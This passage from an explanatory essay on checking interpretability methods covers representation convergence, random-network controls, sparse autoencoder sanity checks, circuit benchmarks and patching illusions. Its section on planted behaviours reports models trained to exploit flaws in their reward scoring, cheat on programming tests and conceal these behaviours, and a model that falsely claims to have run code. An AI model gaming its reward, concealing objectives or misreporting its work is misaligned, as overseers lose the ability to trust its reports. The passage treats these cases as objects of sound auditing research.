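A second network with a different design can't share a fault that lies in the first network's weights. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a common statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and texts as different shadows of one world. The researchers gave pictures to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models. They then listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network and measured how much the lists overlapped. Lists from better language models overlapped more with those from the image networks.

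The highest overlap was about 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is a lot. With 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance (10 ÷ 999), so 0.16 is far above chance but well short of full agreement.

Other similarity scores have a much higher chance level. One popular score, centred kernel alignment, starts with a table for each network of how similar every input is to every other, and then compares the tables. The entries for each input's similarity to itself are large in both tables, whatever the networks contain. For networks with *d* units, *n* inputs and completely unrelated random activations, the uncorrected score is about

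*d* ÷ (*d* + *n*)

With 1,000 inputs, this gives 0.09 for networks with 100 units and 0.80 for networks with 4,000. Networks can therefore look more alike simply because they are larger.

Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić retested the hypothesis in 2026 with a baseline that allows for this. They randomly re-paired the inputs, which destroys any real correspondence between the networks, and recomputed the scores. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared from scores that compare overall structure. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, including between image networks and language models, so a weaker version of the hypothesis seems to hold.

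The remaining agreement may come from the data and not directly from the world. People decide what to photograph and write about, and language models from different companies were trained on much of the same web text. In the earlier example of cars and boats, an image network and a language model could both place boats close to water because people rarely photograph or mention boats on trailers. Boats are usually on water, but how strongly the networks connect the two also depends on the choices of photographers and writers.

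The same caution applies to circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models of different sizes carry out some tasks by similar steps, even when different components perform those steps. This suggests that the steps are better to compare than the individual components. However, one of the cited studies used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. A stronger test would use networks trained on texts that different people collected in different ways.

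### One claim and its checks

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They argue that a model can report and reason with a small part of what it represents. They compare this part to the *global workspace*, which in one theory of the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. They checked their claim in an unusually wide range of ways.

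They identify these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations *h* would change the final layer's activations, at the same word and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for all the words in the model's vocabulary are then

*W* × *J* × *h*

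where *W* is the set of weights that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into words. The highest-scoring words show what the activations would, on average, dispose the model to say. The lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single item in the vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

Gurnee and colleagues tried several versions of the lens, for example by counting only immediate effects or averaging over a different number of texts, and the main results stayed the same. This checks whether the results depend on the settings, but all the versions assume that an average over small changes shows what a representation does.

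They also replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a Spanish passage, and the model answered that the passage was in French (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). This is weak support for the claim, since the lens defines the "French" direction by its power to make the model say "French". The model also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the old currency, which is more informative because the lens hadn't selected the direction for its effect on those words. When the model had only to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish, which we wouldn't expect if the swap simply pushed it towards everything French.

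In another check, the researchers used the lens on models deliberately trained to misbehave. For a model that tended to write malicious code, the lens produced words such as "secretly" and "trick". The models served as test objects because the researchers knew about the bad behaviour without using the lens. But they also knew which words would fit, so the check would be more convincing if someone unaware of the behaviour had read the word lists.

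The retraining experiment depends least on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. If the model reasons with the same representations it uses for speaking, its behaviour should improve even without interruption, and it did. Measuring this improvement did not require the lens. However, training on ethical statements might instead improve behaviour by some route unrelated to the proposed workspace. The researchers found that removing the new contents from the workspace largely undid the improvement. This counts against the alternative explanation, but they needed the lens to decide what to remove.

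People outside Anthropic also examined the work. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on another company's open-weight model. This makes an error peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's programs less likely, although a replication with the same lens can't rule out a fault in the lens. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, pointed out that the first version of the report did not show a sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, as their theory requires. Anthropic's researchers then ran more analyses and reported such a switch for ambiguous evidence. The prediction came from outside the project and could have failed, but the neuroscientists were talking with the researchers while the report was changing, so the two groups weren't working independently.

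Together, the checks make it fairly unlikely that the lens merely produces plausible words. They are weaker evidence for the broader comparison with a workspace, because most of them rely on the lens to identify which representations belong to the workspace.

### The nearest thing to light and electrons

Two methods for interpreting a network can come closest to the independence of Skaer's microscopes if they start from different evidence and rest on different assumptions. One might find a feature from the activations, and the other might work out from the weights which inputs should activate it, as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors. Both methods would still study the same network, just as two microscopes can examine the same specimen.

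The two groups would also need their own prompts and their own people to write the labels. Suppose both claim to have found a feature for "this text is a test". Someone else could prepare 100 new texts, and each group could name the five that should activate its feature most strongly, without seeing the other's list. Two random lists would agree completely about once in 75 million trials, as with the dots in platelets. Even if the lists matched perfectly, the groups could share an error, because both features might respond to something that often accompanies tests, such as unusually tidy wording. The chance of that error would limit how much the agreement could prove, as it did with the platelets.

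To support a claim about networks in general, or about the world, the groups would have to train separate networks on separately collected data. Hu and colleagues recommend also testing claims about the world in ways that are independent of the analysis and, where possible, of the model. An experiment or a new set of measurements would be closer to using an instrument that relies on different physics than any further analysis of the network would be.

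### Does full access make a second technique unnecessary?

Skaer needed a second microscope partly because he couldn't see what the electron beam did to the slice. Someone who has a network's files can read every activation exactly, rerun the same input and change one number while keeping the rest fixed. Dehaene and Naccache call swapping contents inside Claude an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Chanin and colleagues could remove the S component of a feature without changing the rest of it, which no microscopist could have done with one property of a dot. When a researcher can test for a particular error this directly, a second technique may add little, which fits Bovens and Hartmann's finding that it is sometimes better to test the instrument one already has.

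The argument works well for errors in measurement or calculation, but less well for the choice between descriptions, because exact numbers don't determine which description is right. In the example of the two sets of three directions, a researcher could know every activation exactly and still have no reason to prefer one set. Another method that looks only at the same activations wouldn't help, but she could check whether the later layers use the directions in one set separately and those in the other only in combination.

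Full access is also uncommon for the most capable models. Nanda used an open model for his replication, and people outside Anthropic can't repeat the swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the company's permission. Often they can only check the results against those from other networks, which may have learned from much of the same text.

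## Do reading methods pass tests on untrained networks and on networks with known contents?

Researchers who have no independent second method can still test the one they have on a network whose contents they know. A network with random weights serves as a blank control, much as Fischer's protein solutions did for fixatives. A network built to contain a particular structure serves as a test object, like Nobert's ruled plates. Both are easier to make than a blank cell or a blank galaxy, and researchers have used them to show that several common scores are weak evidence of what a network has learned.

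### What a random network still contains

Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers erases what it learned but keeps its layers, units and connections. Its activations also still depend on the input. Suppose a random layer receives the word "good" as (1, 0) and "bad" as (0, 1), its three units have the weights (0.9, −0.4), (−1.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 1.1), and it sets negative results to zero. "Good" then produces the activations (0.9, 0, 0.3) and "bad" produces (0, 0.7, 1.1). A probe can tell the two words apart perfectly from the first unit, even though the layer was never trained.

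Fischer's granules were not in the egg white until he added a fixative, but the random layer does respond differently to the two words. A probe that detects this difference is accurate, though it would be a mistake to conclude that the layer learned the difference in training. A random network is therefore a good control for claims about what a network has learned, but not for claims about what information it contains.

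Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of control well known in 2018 with a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that such maps can still look plausible when the network's weights are random. Some of the methods were apparently tracing edges in the photograph, which doesn't require a trained network.

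In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for probes that randomizes the task instead of the network. A probe for parts of speech learns to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In their *control task*, every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so "wheel" might always be a 7 and "boat" a 3. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. A probe that scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on the control task would be much weaker evidence that the network represents parts of speech than one that scored 96 and 70.

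### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
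- the model as it was before training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained *embeddings* kept (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the network)
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a word's embedding every time the word occurred

For each autoencoder, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features. It then read passages with some words marked and used the label to predict whether those words had activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means no mistakes.

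In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noisy embeddings scored close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits a 2023 finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores could separate a trained one-layer network from a random one.

In the largest model, the average score depended heavily on whether a word entered the network in the same form each time, and very little on what the network had learned. The random versions had consistent words, and their features were easy to label even without trained weights. The noisy version had trained weights but lacked that consistency, and its features were impossible to label.

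Many features of the random networks responded to only one word. In the largest model before training, one feature responded to "papers", but its label described written documents such as academic papers and court documents. The label would help someone predict when the feature is active, but it makes the feature sound like it detects a concept rather than a single word.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In bits, a feature that responds only to "papers" scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. The autoencoders did find something extra in trained networks that the average label score didn't show.

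The researchers suggest two reasons why random networks give such good results. One is that language is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics. Suppose the input *x* is a sum of a few directions *d* with strengths *z*:

*x* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Multiplying it by a table of random weights *W* gives

*Wx* = *z*₁(*Wd*₁) + *z*₂(*Wd*₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and most of them are still zero. An autoencoder can therefore find about as much sparse structure after the random weights are applied as before. Another possible reason is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When the researchers fed unstructured noise into a small random network, an autoencoder could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input had structure. They found some support for both explanations and left open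 which matters more in language models.

The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its later title makes it clearer that the problem is with the scores. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

### Random autoencoders on a trained network

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomize the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version keeps each feature's direction fixed at a random value throughout training. Another uses fixed random values for the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature. A third lets the directions move, but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

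The third version came closest to a fully trained autoencoder. It explained 79 per cent of the variation in Gemma's activations, compared with 85 per cent for the trained one. In another comparison, its labels predicted with 88 per cent accuracy which texts would activate a feature, compared with 90 per cent for the trained one's labels.

However, this version is a poor blank because it could still learn a good deal. A direction that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6) within the limit, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with (0, 1), a direction it was originally orthogonal to. The versions with fully fixed parts explained only 58 and 60 per cent of the variation. When the part that activates each feature was fixed, only about 30 per cent of the features had labels that were more than 70 per cent accurate.

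The evidence against probing scores is stronger. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single feature that best identified a property such as a text's language or sentiment. A fully trained autoencoder scored 0.70, and so did one with fixed random directions. Fixing what activates each feature lowered the score only to 0.65, while guessing would score 0.5. They attribute this to the number of features. The autoencoders for Gemma had 73,728 features, and some will match almost any property by chance.

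### A significance test with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem using BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, as the researchers expected, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, probably because a word like "terrible" still produces distinct activations in a random network, which a probe can learn to recognize.

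Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations but not the probe's success, which is a real effect. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. A researcher applies the same method to *B* random networks and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (*B* + 1)

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 20 random networks there are 21 places, so it would come first by chance 1 time in 21. The smallest possible *p* is therefore 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matches or beats the trained one, *p* rises to 2 ÷ 21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant.

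Twenty networks are therefore enough for only one test. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately, with the simplest correction for multiple tests, requires a *p* of at most 0.05 ÷ 12, or 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one needs fewer networks, because it is a single test. A random network would still pass a test against fully random networks about 1 time in 20, although the paper says that no dead salmons can remain after such a test.

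The researchers tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each.

Sentiment probes trained on 1,000 film-review sentences did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish any of those layers from the random networks. BERT's advantage over the random networks tended to grow in the later layers, so the test result is not good evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

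For parts of speech, the trained BERT did best in its middle layers, and only those layers passed. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is available from the words themselves and is preserved by random layers, so the trained network's advantage over the random ones is the better measure of what it computes.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia 160M. Earlier researchers had taken success at this task as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. After the last random layer, this fell to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer their advantage was about 25 times the standard deviation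 among the random networks. The difference is almost certainly real, but it's far smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest, because the embeddings already contained much of the location information.

### Controls that remove less

Keeping the trained embeddings made the last of these controls more specific. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other partial controls for different questions.

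| What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffles the labels on the examples | Would the procedure find a pattern where there is none? |
| Randomizes everything except the embeddings | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| Randomizes one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Rotates the activations | Does the result depend on individual units? |
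| Uses a partly trained network | Was the result already there at that stage of training? |

Rotation is the least obvious of these. In the earlier example, a photograph of a car produced the activations (4, 2, 0) and one of a boat produced (0, 1, 3). One rotation turns these into (4, 0, 2) and about (−0.3, 2.7, 1.7). It preserves the lengths of the two patterns and the angle between them, so a probe that uses weighted sums can separate cars from boats as well as before. But the third unit, which responded only to the boat, now responds slightly more to the car than to the boat. A claim about that unit should therefore fail after the rotation, and if it doesn't, the method was not measuring the unit.

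A researcher can also rotate the activations inside a working network and run the later layers on the result. The rotation preserves the information, but the later layers were trained on activations in their original orientation, so the network's answers should get worse if they depend on that information.

Testing a probe on shuffled labels can't replace testing it on a random network. The sentiment probe would fail on shuffled labels whether BERT was trained or random, because in both cases it relied on real differences between words. Someone who used only the shuffled-label test would have found nothing wrong.

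### Networks with a known circuit

To check whether a method misses things, researchers need a network whose workings they know, and the most direct way to get one is to write it. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which translates a short program into the weights of a network built like a language model, so that each step of the program has a known place in the network. But these weights are very different from those that training produces. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues therefore released InterpBench, a set of networks with more realistic weights, trained to carry out circuits chosen in advance.

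Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a known circuit for *MIB*, their benchmark of reading methods. The network completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Each method scores every connection in the network for importance, and the researchers measure the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit scores higher than one from outside it. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

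For the ordinary language models in the benchmark, nobody knows the true circuit. The researchers instead keep only the proposed circuit working and calculate

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with nothing left) ÷ (full network's score − score with nothing left)

If the full network scores 5, the circuit 4 and the network with everything removed 1, the faithfulness is (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.75. The measurement is repeated for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network to all of it, so that a method can't score well just by proposing a large circuit. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't make the ordinary models into test objects with known contents, because more than one circuit can reproduce the same answer.

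Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to switch off found the best circuits. In a separate contest to locate particular concepts, a method that researchers train for the concept they want did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's individual units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several sets of results and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits.

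### Data with known features

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders without a network by making up features, adding them together to imitate activations, and checking whether the autoencoder recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues tested four popular kinds of autoencoder on combinations of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional activation space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly the right number of features.

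When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variation but found almost none of the true features. One found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. TopK had been the least consistent between seeds in the comparison of 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, so a less consistent kind of autoencoder can be more accurate.

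In a more realistic test, the rarest features appeared about once in 300,000 examples and the most common about once in 16. All four kinds now explained 71 per cent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common.

The high figure for explained variation is less surprising given how often each feature occurs. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activations. An autoencoder can rebuild much of the data from these features and approximate the rest. Its reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence of whether it has recovered the rare features, which may be the ones a researcher most wants to find.

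Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a larger test with 16,384 features in a space of 768 activations. Many of the features form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog", and some tend to occur together. None of the autoencoders they tried recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders found the best features but were relatively poor at reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders were good at reconstruction because they exploited accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features, so a researcher judging by reconstruction would have chosen the wrong kind.

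Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes training autoencoders on this data and checking whether the ones with better probing scores also match the true features better. Nobody could make that comparison on a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

### Models with a planted behaviour

The test objects most similar to everyday models are language models retrained to have a hidden behavior. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams who didn't know about it to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

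Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable by using an AI investigator. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each copy on either sample conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

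| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the network's internals. Tools that do, including sparse autoencoders and steering, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average in any group.

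These figures depend on the investigator as well as the tool. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another model, features about regulation and government led the investigator to a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 runs out of 16, compared with 1 without the autoencoder. A better investigator might learn more from the same readings, just as a trained microscopist sees more through the same lens.

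One of the ten guesses could also be right by luck, since "flattery" is a reasonable guess about almost any chatbot. The comparison largely controls for this because the plain investigator also had ten guesses. A run on unmodified Llama would directly measure how often the guesses name a behaviour that nobody planted.

Researchers also need to check the test models, because if a tool finds nothing in a model that barely shows its planted behaviour, the tool may not be at fault. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen 3 14B. They filtered the models by how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour compared with the original Qwen model, then tested seven.

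### Are made-to-order networks too unlike real ones?

Gage objected that ordinary microscopy never involves the conditions of Abbe's experiments. One can object similarly to tests with synthetic features and planted secrets, because training may arrange information in ways that no designer would think of. A method could fail on made-up data because it depends on a regularity that only real networks have.

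Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a "lower-bound test". Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, and in the synthetic data this is true by design. If an autoencoder can't find the directions there, we have little reason to trust it on a language model, where the assumption may be false.

This argument is good when the artificial case is easier in every way that matters, but that isn't guaranteed. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, so each direction typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. In the larger benchmark the cosine is about 0.15, which its designers estimate is similar to what a billion features would have in Gemma 2 2B. If they are right, the smaller test is more crowded than a real model, and harder in this respect. TopK's near-perfect result shows that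 the test was not impossible, at least when all features were equally common, but crowding may partly explain why the other three kinds failed.

Some evidence suggests that results on synthetic data carry over to language models. The larger benchmark reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models, including the strong features and weak reconstruction of Matryoshka autoencoders. But the designers knew about these patterns and included hierarchies partly because autoencoders struggle with them, so the match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. A stronger test would be to use synthetic data to make a prediction about a new kind of autoencoder, and then confirm it on a language model.

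Tests that use planted behaviours may be too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow retraining changes a small and readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely. A tool that finds planted behaviours could therefore still miss those that emerged naturally.

Kane and colleagues address this by applying the same method to planted behaviours and then to natural ones. They retrain a small, randomly chosen part of a model's weights on examples of a behaviour and measure how readily the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour should need less retraining. They first trained five models with hidden behaviours and five matching models without them. Ten prompting methods could not distinguish the models in each pair, but limited retraining could.

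Kane and colleagues then turned to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and other researchers had found it only through a large search for prompts that trigger it. When Kane and colleagues retrained 5 per cent of the adjustable weights, the model reached 64 per cent of the score it reached when they retrained all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found, the figure was zero. The results agree with the search in all three cases, although the search could have missed the latter two behaviours.

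## Does changing a feature show that it is real?

Blank networks and planted behaviours test a reading method on something other than the network a researcher wants to understand. She can test a reading on that network directly by changing the feature and watching what happens. Ian Hacking gave microscopists similar advice, "Don't just peer: interfere", and his main example in *Microscopes* is microinjection. The experimenter makes a tiny glass needle under the microscope, pushes it through a cell wall and turns a screw on a plunger large enough to hold, which makes fluid ooze from the needle's tip. Hacking also describes bursting the cell wall and having to try again on another specimen.

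A successful injection supports the image because the needle doesn't depend on the lens. Suppose the experimenter aims at a spot where the image shows a small sac, and the sac swells when she injects fluid. Something there is holding the fluid, since a sac that existed only in the lens wouldn't be expected to swell. The injection doesn't show what the sac does, though, and bursting the cell would be even less informative, because that stops everything the cell does.

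### From needles to patches

The nearest counterpart in a neural network is patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If patching one component from the first sentence into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

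A researcher can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the component alone:

new activations = old activations + (strength in the source − strength in the target) × direction

In the earlier example of cars and boats, the "wheel" direction was (0.8, 0.6, 0), with a strength of 4.4 in the car photograph and 0.6 in the boat photograph. Patching it from the car into the boat gives

(0, 1, 3) + 3.8 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (3.04, 3.28, 3)

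If the answer changes to "car", the direction can affect the answer. Steering uses the same arithmetic, but the researcher chooses how much to add. In *ablation*, she removes a feature or switches off part of the network. Removing the "wheel" feature changes the activations for the car photograph from (4, 2, 0) to (0.48, −0.64, 0). The units in this network never produce negative numbers, so a changed answer might be due to the missing feature or to activations that the network could never have produced.

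Changing a feature is a less independent test than Hacking's example of injecting a cell under a microscope, where the needle works separately from the lens. The researcher uses the same direction to read the feature and to change it. She may also have picked that direction because changing it had the effect she wanted, and in that case the effect is weak evidence that the feature is real.

### Checking a substitute against the original

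In 2025 Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which show how features contribute to a model's answer to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) explains that the graphs describe a "replacement model". To build it, researchers replace some blocks of units in the original model with a more readable component trained to imitate them. Like a sparse autoencoder, this component uses a few features at a time from a long list.

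A graph of the substitute could differ from how the original model works, so the developers also changed features in the original and checked whether the effects matched the graph. Their best-known example is a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph went from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the developers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the original model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since nobody had trained the California features to produce that word. The graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model probably didn't rely on the intermediate step alone.

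The substitute never reproduces the original exactly, so *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making these graphs, includes "error nodes" alongside the features. If a block adds 10 to the score for "Austin" and the features account for 7, the error node supplies the other 3. This makes the total correct, but the error node has no label and the graph doesn't show what produced it, so it could hide an important step. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on, so it doesn't explain why the model drew on "Dallas".

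Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. The developers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from that quarter. The interventions therefore support particular graphs, but they do not show that the method is reliable on an arbitrary prompt. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from several organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work.

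### A path the network doesn't use

Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can produce exactly the expected answer by a route the network never normally uses. Their simplest network copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also contains the number but is disconnected from the output, while the second is connected but always zero.

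Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction halfway between the first two units. The first unit differs by 4 between the inputs, and the second doesn't differ. The patch splits this difference between them, adding 2 to each, so the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would also give 5, so the researcher can't tell from the output that she has activated a dormant pathway.

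Language models have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, a block of 3,072 units passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in that block have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the task with Mary and John, where the model must give the name that occurs only once. Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 passes along whether the repeated name came first or second, and found no significant role for the block of units in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that block so that patching it would reverse the model's preference. They trained another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They tested both on sentences with new names, places and wording, then removed the part of each direction that had no effect on the relevant later steps.

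| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

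A fall of 100 per cent means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. Patching the direction in the block reduced the preference by almost half, but most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that couldn't reach later layers. Patching the whole block slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect, so the search failed a control test in which the block contained nothing learned.

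The direction in the residual stream held up much better. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction that the researchers found separately, by calculating which change would most shift the later layers' attention from one name to the other. Two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03.

The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, patching a single direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated the effect. Makelov and colleagues think this explains why other researchers could overwrite a fact by editing layers where it didn't seem to be stored. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

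### Was it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues criticized, objected to calling these results illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argued that such directions are facts about how networks represent information.

They first applied the removal test to the third unit in the copying network, which both sides agree truly carries the number. Removing the disconnected part of its direction left an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 per cent of the original change, so the test appeared to wrongly rule out this unit.

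This result depends on a detail of scaling. Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter one, and Makelov and colleagues' program stretches it back to length 1. With stretching, the output works out to 5, so the true direction passes, although Wu and colleagues say that stretching makes the failure worse. The false direction passes too. Without stretching, the false direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the true one. The test can't identify the true direction in this network either way, because only one combination of the three units affects the output. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction between the true and false directions artificial in this example.

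Wu and colleagues also read the 4.2 per cent of switched answers as a failure to find anything, since they routinely got much higher figures, such as 85 per cent, in their own studies. They warned that the preference score can exaggerate an effect. If a model's probability for the right name drops from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, its preference falls by about half, but its answer stays the same.

That example is extreme. GPT-2 typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent fall in the log odds would reduce that to roughly 6 to 1. Changing one part this way rarely switches the answer, but as Makelov and colleagues point out, changing three parts with the same effect would.

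Wu and colleagues' criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model give the answer from the other prompt, and it would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups agree about GPT-2 more than their language suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they switched about 70 per cent of answers by patching in the residual stream and 4 per cent by patching in the block. Neither group thinks the block normally carries much information about the order of the names. The dormant pathway is an artifact of the patch for a researcher asking how GPT-2 chose "Mary", but it may still be useful to someone who only wants to control the answer.

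### When other parts take over

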